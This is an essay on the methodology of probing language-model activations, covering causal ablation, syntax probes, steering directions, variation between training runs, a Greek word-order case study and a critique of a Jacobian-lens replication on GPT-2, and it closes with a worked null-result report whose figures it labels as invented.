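The clearest warning comes from Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, on examples where the answer depends on exactly two features. One is how the two swapped words are related, as "dog" is to "animal". The other is whether the context allows a swap to the more general word ("some dogs bark" implies "some animals bark") or to the more specific one ("no animals bark" implies "no dogs bark"). These are the results for one model:

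| What they removed from the last layer | Change in accuracy, from 79.8% |
|---|---|
| Relation between the words | +0.1 points |
| Type of context | −0.1 |
| Both features | +0.3 |
| The correct answer itself | −1.6 |

The attempt to remove the correct answer from the vector must have failed. The model computes its answer from the edited vector alone and is still right 78% of the time, so the vector still contains the information. Standard classifiers of this type have a nonlinear hidden layer between the vector and the answer, which could use information that a linear probe can't detect. The usual reasoning would instead conclude that the model doesn't use the correct answer to give the correct answer. The method doesn't always fail, since removing the correct answer in a second model lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

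Removing a few random directions had no effect in these models either, so the random control couldn't show whether the property was unused or the edit was too small to matter. This weakens the phrase-boundary result, which involved only 22 to 36 directions. Rozanova and colleagues propose keeping only the probe's directions and deleting all the others instead. Accuracy then rose faster and more steadily than with random directions. But some draws of as few as three random directions could match the full model, so this comparison needs many draws.

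Other parts of the model can also make up for the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent compensation comes from components that were already counteracting the disabled one before the edit. Suppose one component adds 4 to a token's score and a later one always subtracts half of what the first adds, for a net gain of 2. If the first is deleted, the second subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4, even though no component has compensated for the deletion.

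Finally, the task may be unable to register a change. Tucker and colleagues studied two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found no sign that either used syntax. But on the test sentences, both models always answered that one sentence followed from the other, whatever the edit. A constant answer can't reveal an effect, as with the model that always denied any change to its activations. A positive control would show whether any edit of that size can change the answer.

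### Syntax probes and syntax tests

If models relied on exactly the information that syntax probes recover, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of syntax probe to recover which words depend on which, and used each model's best layer, usually in the first half of the stack. They measured grammatical errors with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

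| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (distances between words in the tree) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal version of the structural probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word (which word each word depends on) | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Models with a probe score 10 points higher did 1.3 points better on BLiMP (a slope of 0.133). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to was significantly related to a syntax probe's score. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word similarity predicted success on irregular word forms. On three of four difficult test sets, whether the structural probe found the crucial grammatical link agreed with whether the model got the sentence right only 40 to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe finds the link in half the sentences,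 unrelated outcomes would agree 50% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance "at all", which is too strong. The structural probe's figures imply a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.57. The true interval is probably wider, because many of the models belong to the same families. The study shows that probe scores are a poor substitute for testing grammar directly, but it doesn't rule out a moderate correlation.

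A low syntax-probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model will make grammatical errors. The model may just encode syntax in a way that the probe detects poorly. The study also doesn't show that models don't use the information the probes detect, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't edit any activations.

### Detecting, steering and removing

Safety researchers use a probe direction to detect a behaviour such as refusal, and they add or subtract the direction to steer the model. Successful steering shows that adding or subtracting enough of the direction can change the behaviour. Removing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

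Directions often failed this test in small experiments posted to an online forum in 2026. The experiments covered refusal in three models and sycophancy in one of them, with two ways of finding each direction, which gave eight cases. Removing the direction reduced the behaviour in four cases and failed to reduce it in three. In the eighth, removal failed at three of four stages of training. The write-up describes all the directions as able to detect and steer, but one had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than chance at detection. The experiments covered too few models and behaviours to estimate a general failure rate.

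A direction can be used to detect and steer a behavior even when removing it leaves the behavior in place. Suppose the first coordinate decides whether a model refuses and the second tracks how formal the prompt is. In the training data, refused prompts lie at (1, 3) and answered ones at (−1, −3), so the direction between the averages is (1, 3). It separates the two groups perfectly, and a large push along it reverses the first coordinate. But projecting it out moves a moderately formal prompt at (1, 0) only to (0.9, −0.3), so the model still refuses.

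A direction can also have a strong causal effect even when a probe restricted to it classifies poorly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, the direction with the strongest causal effect distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on the full vector reached 100%. Conversely, *Much Easier Said Than Done* found that in image networks, removing the units that linear probes rank as most important reduced performance only slightly.

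### Late layers whose work is done

Removing grammatical number from the noun's representation stopped lowering BERT's accuracy after layer 8, while removing it from the hidden verb's representation lowered accuracy only after layer 9. By then the number information had moved from the noun to the verb, mostly through other words. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but blocking every word's attention to the noun lowered it by up to 40.

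In BERT, the noun's vector still encoded the noun's grammatical number in the final layer. A next-token model is less likely to keep this information, because its late vectors increasingly represent the next token. A probe at the noun could therefore fail at layer 24 even though the model had used the noun's number at layer 12 to choose the verb. The null result would be correct about layer 24 but would not show whether the model uses grammatical number.

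A model can also use a property in early layers where probes read it poorly. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words BERT had to predict, removing part-of-speech information hurt its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. To claim that a model doesn't use a property at all, a researcher would have to remove it at every layer and position that might carry it, and then show that the removal had worked.

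## How much can one small case study establish?

One well-tested case can refute a claim about all models or show that something is possible, but it can't show how common it is. A null result from one model therefore doesn't support a negative conclusion about transformers in general.

### What one case can settle

Suppose a carefully controlled experiment finds that linear probes can't read sentiment from one model's last layer.

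| Claim | What the result does to it |
|---|---|
| Linear probes can read sentiment from every transformer's last layer | Refutes it |
| There is a transformer where they can't | Establishes it |
| They can't in most transformers | Gives very weak support |
| They can't in any transformer | Fails to refute it |

The weakness of the support for "most" can be calculated. If a share p of all models shows an effect, the chance that n randomly chosen models all show it is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the smallest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

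| Models tested, all showing the effect | Smallest compatible share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even these bounds are optimistic, because researchers choose models for being open, popular and small enough to run, not at random.

Lee and colleagues apply the same logic to the linear representation hypothesis. A single counterexample, such as the circular representation of the days of the week, refutes the strong version, which holds that networks represent all the features they use as directions. The weak version holds only that networks represent some features this way. No number of failed probes can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the probed features weren't among them.

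A refutation also depends on the quality of its experiment. The linear probe's failure on Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample to the strong version until Nanda changed the labels and a linear probe worked.

### Why more sentences don't replace more models

A probing study samples sentences, properties, readouts, training runs and models. A large sample of one of these doesn't make up for having only a single example of another.

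Suppose that a probe's true accuracy averages 70% across models, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between models. A researcher tests M models on N sentences in total, with different sentences for each model. The standard error of the estimated average, in points, is about

√(5² / M + 2,100 / N)

where 2,100 is the variance from a single right-or-wrong answer (0.7 × 0.3, in squared points).

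| Models | Total test sentences | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6.8 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |

With one model, the error can never fall below 5 points. Ten models with 100 sentences each give a much better estimate than one model with 100,000 sentences. A researcher with one model also can't tell how large the error is, since measuring the differences between models requires more than one.

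The same applies to properties and datasets. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" but less than 30% on a larger set. They also point out that two studies of "gender" may measure different properties. One may test whether the vector for "king" can be turned into the vector for "queen", and another how a model handles sentences about nurses.

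### How much training runs differ

Two models with the same architecture and training data can differ, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in a random order. To measure this variation, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained BERT 25 times with different random seeds. They distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one set of trained weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. A developer who wants to monitor one deployed model needs only claims about that artifact, while a researcher who writes that "BERT encodes syntax" is usually making a claim about the procedure.

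Their main example effectively uses a nonlinear probe, a small network that takes BERT's frozen vectors and predicts which person a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the gender skew of the network's predictions and the actual gender balance in US labour statistics. Accuracy hardly varied between the 25 models (62.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

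Some of that range came from training the small network, which Sellam and colleagues did five times per model. The standard deviation of the models' average scores was 0.11, but it would have been 0.05 if the choice of BERT model made no difference. The corresponding variances are 0.0121 and 0.0025, so about 80% of the variance came from BERT's own training run. After more thorough testing, two of the models scored 0.37 and 0.57, a significant difference (p = 0.009). If these had been two different architectures with one model each, a researcher could easily have attributed the difference to the architecture.

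Sellam and colleagues then compared two ways of reducing the bias by swapping male and female pronouns in the training data. One continued the training of existing models and the other trained 25 new models from scratch. The second method's bias score was lower by about 0.06. To test this difference, they used a procedure that resamples both models and occupations:

1. For each method, draw 25 models at random from its 25, allowing repeats.
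2. Draw 60 occupations in the same way.
3. Recalculate the difference in bias.
4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign.

They also ran versions that resampled only one of the two:

| What varies | What the p-value covers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Models only | New training runs, same occupations | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | Same models, new occupations | 0.053 |
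| Both | New training runs and new occupations | 0.132 |

A researcher who ignored the uncertainty from the choice of occupations would have reported a clear effect, but the full analysis is inconclusive. A study of one model can only produce a p-value that accounts for the choice of occupations, because its data can't show how much the result depends on the training run.

The original BERT isn't entirely typical either. It scored higher than all 25 new models on one standard benchmark and lower than them on another, though small differences in the training set-up may partly explain this.

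Ordinary probing scores seem to vary less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and probed for seven properties, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Scores and code lengths were largely consistent between runs. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and worse performance on several benchmarks. So a single run will usually be representative, but a researcher with only one wouldn't know if it was an outlier. The probes read a learned weighted average of all the layers, so the stable scores don't show that a probe on one late layer would be equally stable.

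Training runs with similar average scores can still behave differently on individual examples. Two Pythia models of the same size, from different training runs, agreed only moderately on the answers to multiple-choice questions (about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An explanation of why a probe failed on particular sentences therefore depends more on the choice of training run than an average result does.

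### Greek word order in three related models

In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) argue from a small case study for a general account of the late-layer drop. In Greek, the relative clause in "The teacher that the student likes is leaving" can begin with either its subject or its verb. Case endings show who likes whom, so both versions contain the same words and mean the same thing. Zacharopoulos and colleagues called the subject-first order canonical and trained probes to tell the two orders apart.

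Their main experiment used 128 sentences and an 8-billion-parameter Greek version of Llama 3.1. They repeated it with 1,024 sentences and on two closely related models, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned on Greek financial texts. In all these tests, the probes did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones.

This null result comes from a very narrow readout. For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues gave the probe only four numbers summarizing all the activations after the word for "that": their mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outlying values are). A signal that raises some coordinates and lowers others equally could leave all four unchanged. A few coordinates with very large values could also dominate them. The drop therefore doesn't show that a linear probe on the full activation vectors would fail.

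The main experiment was also small. With 64 sentences per order and the usual correction for cross-validation, the smallest detectable AUC is about 0.68. With 1,024 sentences it is about 0.56, if the sentences are independent. They are probably not fully independent, because they all share one basic structure and a vocabulary of 50 noun stems and 13 verbs.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues' more ambitious claim is that the late layers recode word order towards the canonical form rather than simply losing it. They trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 together and tested it on earlier layers. It labelled 99.3% of the non-canonical sentences as canonical, the figure in the abstract, but it also gave that label to 98.0% of the canonical sentences. The probe gave nearly every sentence the same label, and its accuracy was 49.3%.

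A difference in scale between layers could produce these rates. Suppose one of the four statistics averages 8 for canonical sentences and 12 for non-canonical ones in the late layers, so the probe labels anything below 10 canonical. In the early layers, where activations are smaller, the averages might be 0.8 and 1.2. The probe would then label every sentence canonical, even though non-canonical sentences still have the higher values and the AUC could be 1.

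The AUC was below 0.5, meaning that the ranking was reversed. A constant shift can't explain this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The weights of probes trained on single layers also changed sign around layer 22. Together, these results suggest that the relation between the four statistics and word order actually reverses.

When a probe combines several statistics, its ranking of sentences can reverse between layers even if no single statistic changes direction. Suppose the late probe subtracts a second statistic from a first to cancel noise they share. In the late layers, non-canonical sentences are higher than canonical ones by 3 on the first statistic and by 1 on the second, so they score 2 points higher overall. If the differences in the early layers are 1 and 3, non-canonical sentences score 2 points lower on the same probe. Zacharopoulos and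 colleagues report that the weights on all four statistics changed sign together, which makes this explanation less likely. But many of the weights after layer 22 come from probes that performed close to chance, so they are less reliable than those from the middle layers.

Even a genuine reversal wouldn't show recoding towards the canonical form. If late layers turned non-canonical sentences into canonical ones, the difference between the two groups would shrink towards zero. In a reversal, the groups swap sides, which is equally consistent with canonical sentences moving towards the non-canonical side and with non-canonical sentences moving towards the canonical side.

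The late layers' shift towards representing the next token could also explain the result. In early layers, the vectors after "that" mostly represent the same words in both versions. If each late vector instead represents the next word, the analysis misses the first word of the clause, because the model predicts that word at "that", which the analysis excludes. The missing word is "the" in one version and "likes" in the other. The four statistics could therefore relate differently to word order even if the model doesn't recode syntax.

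Two tests would help to decide between these accounts:

- **Is there a reversal in the vectors?** Researchers could standardise each layer separately and train a late-layer probe on the full vectors, then test it on early layers with new nouns and verbs. An AUC that stayed below 0.5 would rule out scale and the four-number summary as causes.
- **Do non-canonical sentences become canonical?** Researchers could measure how far each version of a sentence moves towards the other between layers. They could then swap the late vectors of the two versions and check whether the model's predictions change. They would also need a construction where the canonical order isn't the one with the subject first, since the present sentences can't separate the two.

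The three models add little to the generality of the result, because they share most of their training. If their results correlate at 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, so the three models provide about as much evidence as 3 / 2.8, or 1.1, independent models. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one language and one construction, but the title makes a claim about transformers. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, in one family of Greek-tuned models, four summary statistics distinguish two word orders in the middle layers, and that the relation between these statistics and word order probably reverses in later layers. If so, a late-layer drop isn't always a gradual weakening of the same code.

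### The Jacobian lens on GPT-2

A negative result about a method can be as hard to generalise as one about a model. In September 2026, a report on an online forum compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium and concluded that the Jacobian lens "does not work" on either. For 60 new prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer, the lenses were one rank apart.

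The report includes two useful checks on the code. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens, as it should, and the calculated derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network. Neither check tests how the code averages the derivatives. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of published lenses, warn that using the wrong neighbouring layer gives a matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the correct one, so the error is easy to mistake for noise. *Silent Dissent* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a rewritten version of the code matched the original to within 10⁻⁸ on the same model.

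The averaging clearly mattered on GPT-2. Leaving the first 16 positions of each text out of the average improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. This may be because GPT-2's vectors at the first position are very unusual. The logit lens still performed better than the Jacobian lens at every layer.

The small number of texts used to fit the lens is a less serious problem than it seems. The report used 30 texts and then 150, while the original work used 1,000. But Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as 10 were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

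A bigger problem is that the report measured how well the Jacobian lens predicts the next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that this lens was the worst of three at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, and they consider this a strength because the lens isn't meant to anticipate the output. So the main GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper.

A second test in the report is closer to the lens's purpose because it covers tokens up to five places ahead. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens loses only 10.8 nats per token. If the report is comparing average losses in log-probability, as the unit suggests, and the logit lens lost even 3 nats, the Jacobian lens did worse than guessing evenly. Its predictions must then have been confidently wrong, which could result from a fault in the fit or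 from a few very large coordinates. The report also says the gap widened in the larger model, but its figures there are 5.0 to 7.3 nats, smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance. Within the larger model, the gap grew as the predicted tokens got further ahead.

The report handled one misleading success well. With only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries kept, the Jacobian lens did better at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The kept entries mostly reflected two of GPT-2's very large coordinates. A lens can rank the right answer highly by always listing common tokens first, because the right answer is often a common token. Removing a term linked to token frequency worsened the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of its early success had also come from frequency.

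GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, so a new method has less room to improve on it there than in most models. The post that introduced the logit lens, *interpreting GPT*, used GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the method "often brittle", and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that it fails entirely on models such as BLOOM and OPT.

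Results on other models are more favourable to the Jacobian lens, though mixed. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda describes a replication on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6, using 25 texts. The lens found the expected intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors. The poetry and arithmetic experiments did not replicate, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On questions that need two facts, editing the final answer worked better than editing the intermediate step, so this test gave little support to the original claim. Another reproduction, on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, reported that five of six headline findings held, most clearly in the largest model.

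*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B, looking for answers that the model seemed to represent but didn't give. In the layers between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens found 21. The difference is small, and some of the extra cases could be false positives.

The GPT-2 report therefore supports only the conclusion that the Jacobian lens, as fitted there, is a worse guide to the next token than the logit lens in two small models. This doesn't contradict the lens's inventors, who never claimed that it was better for every purpose in every model. To test what they did claim, a researcher would need questions that GPT-2 can answer only by working out an intermediate concept, and would then check which lens detects that concept. GPT-2 small may be able to answer very few such questions.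 If so, there is little for either lens to detect, and a failure there is weak evidence about larger models.

### A null result written out in full

The following paragraph shows how a researcher could report a null result from a single late layer. The figures are invented.

Linear probes at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers, one released set of weights) could not distinguish positive from negative film reviews. An unrelated sentence, such as "The capital of France is", followed each review, and the probes used the residual stream at that sentence's last token. They were logistic regressions on standardised vectors, trained on 5,000 reviews, with the penalty chosen on 1,000 others. On 2,000 test reviews of different films, half of them positive, the AUC was 0.51 (90% interval 0.49 to 0.53), within the range of 0.45 to 0.55 fixed in advance as too close to chance to matter. The test had 80%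 power to detect an AUC of 0.53, and with shuffled labels the AUC averaged 0.50. The same procedure detected a planted difference of half a standard deviation in 93 of 100 runs. It also identified the review's sentiment at layer 14 (AUC 0.88) and, at layer 26, whether the country in the added sentence was in Europe (AUC 0.98). These results do not show that layer 26 lacks information about the review, that a nonlinear probe or a probe at another token would fail, or that the model never uses the review's sentiment. Because they come from one model and one kind of text, they also give no estimate of how often other models or training runs would produce the same result.
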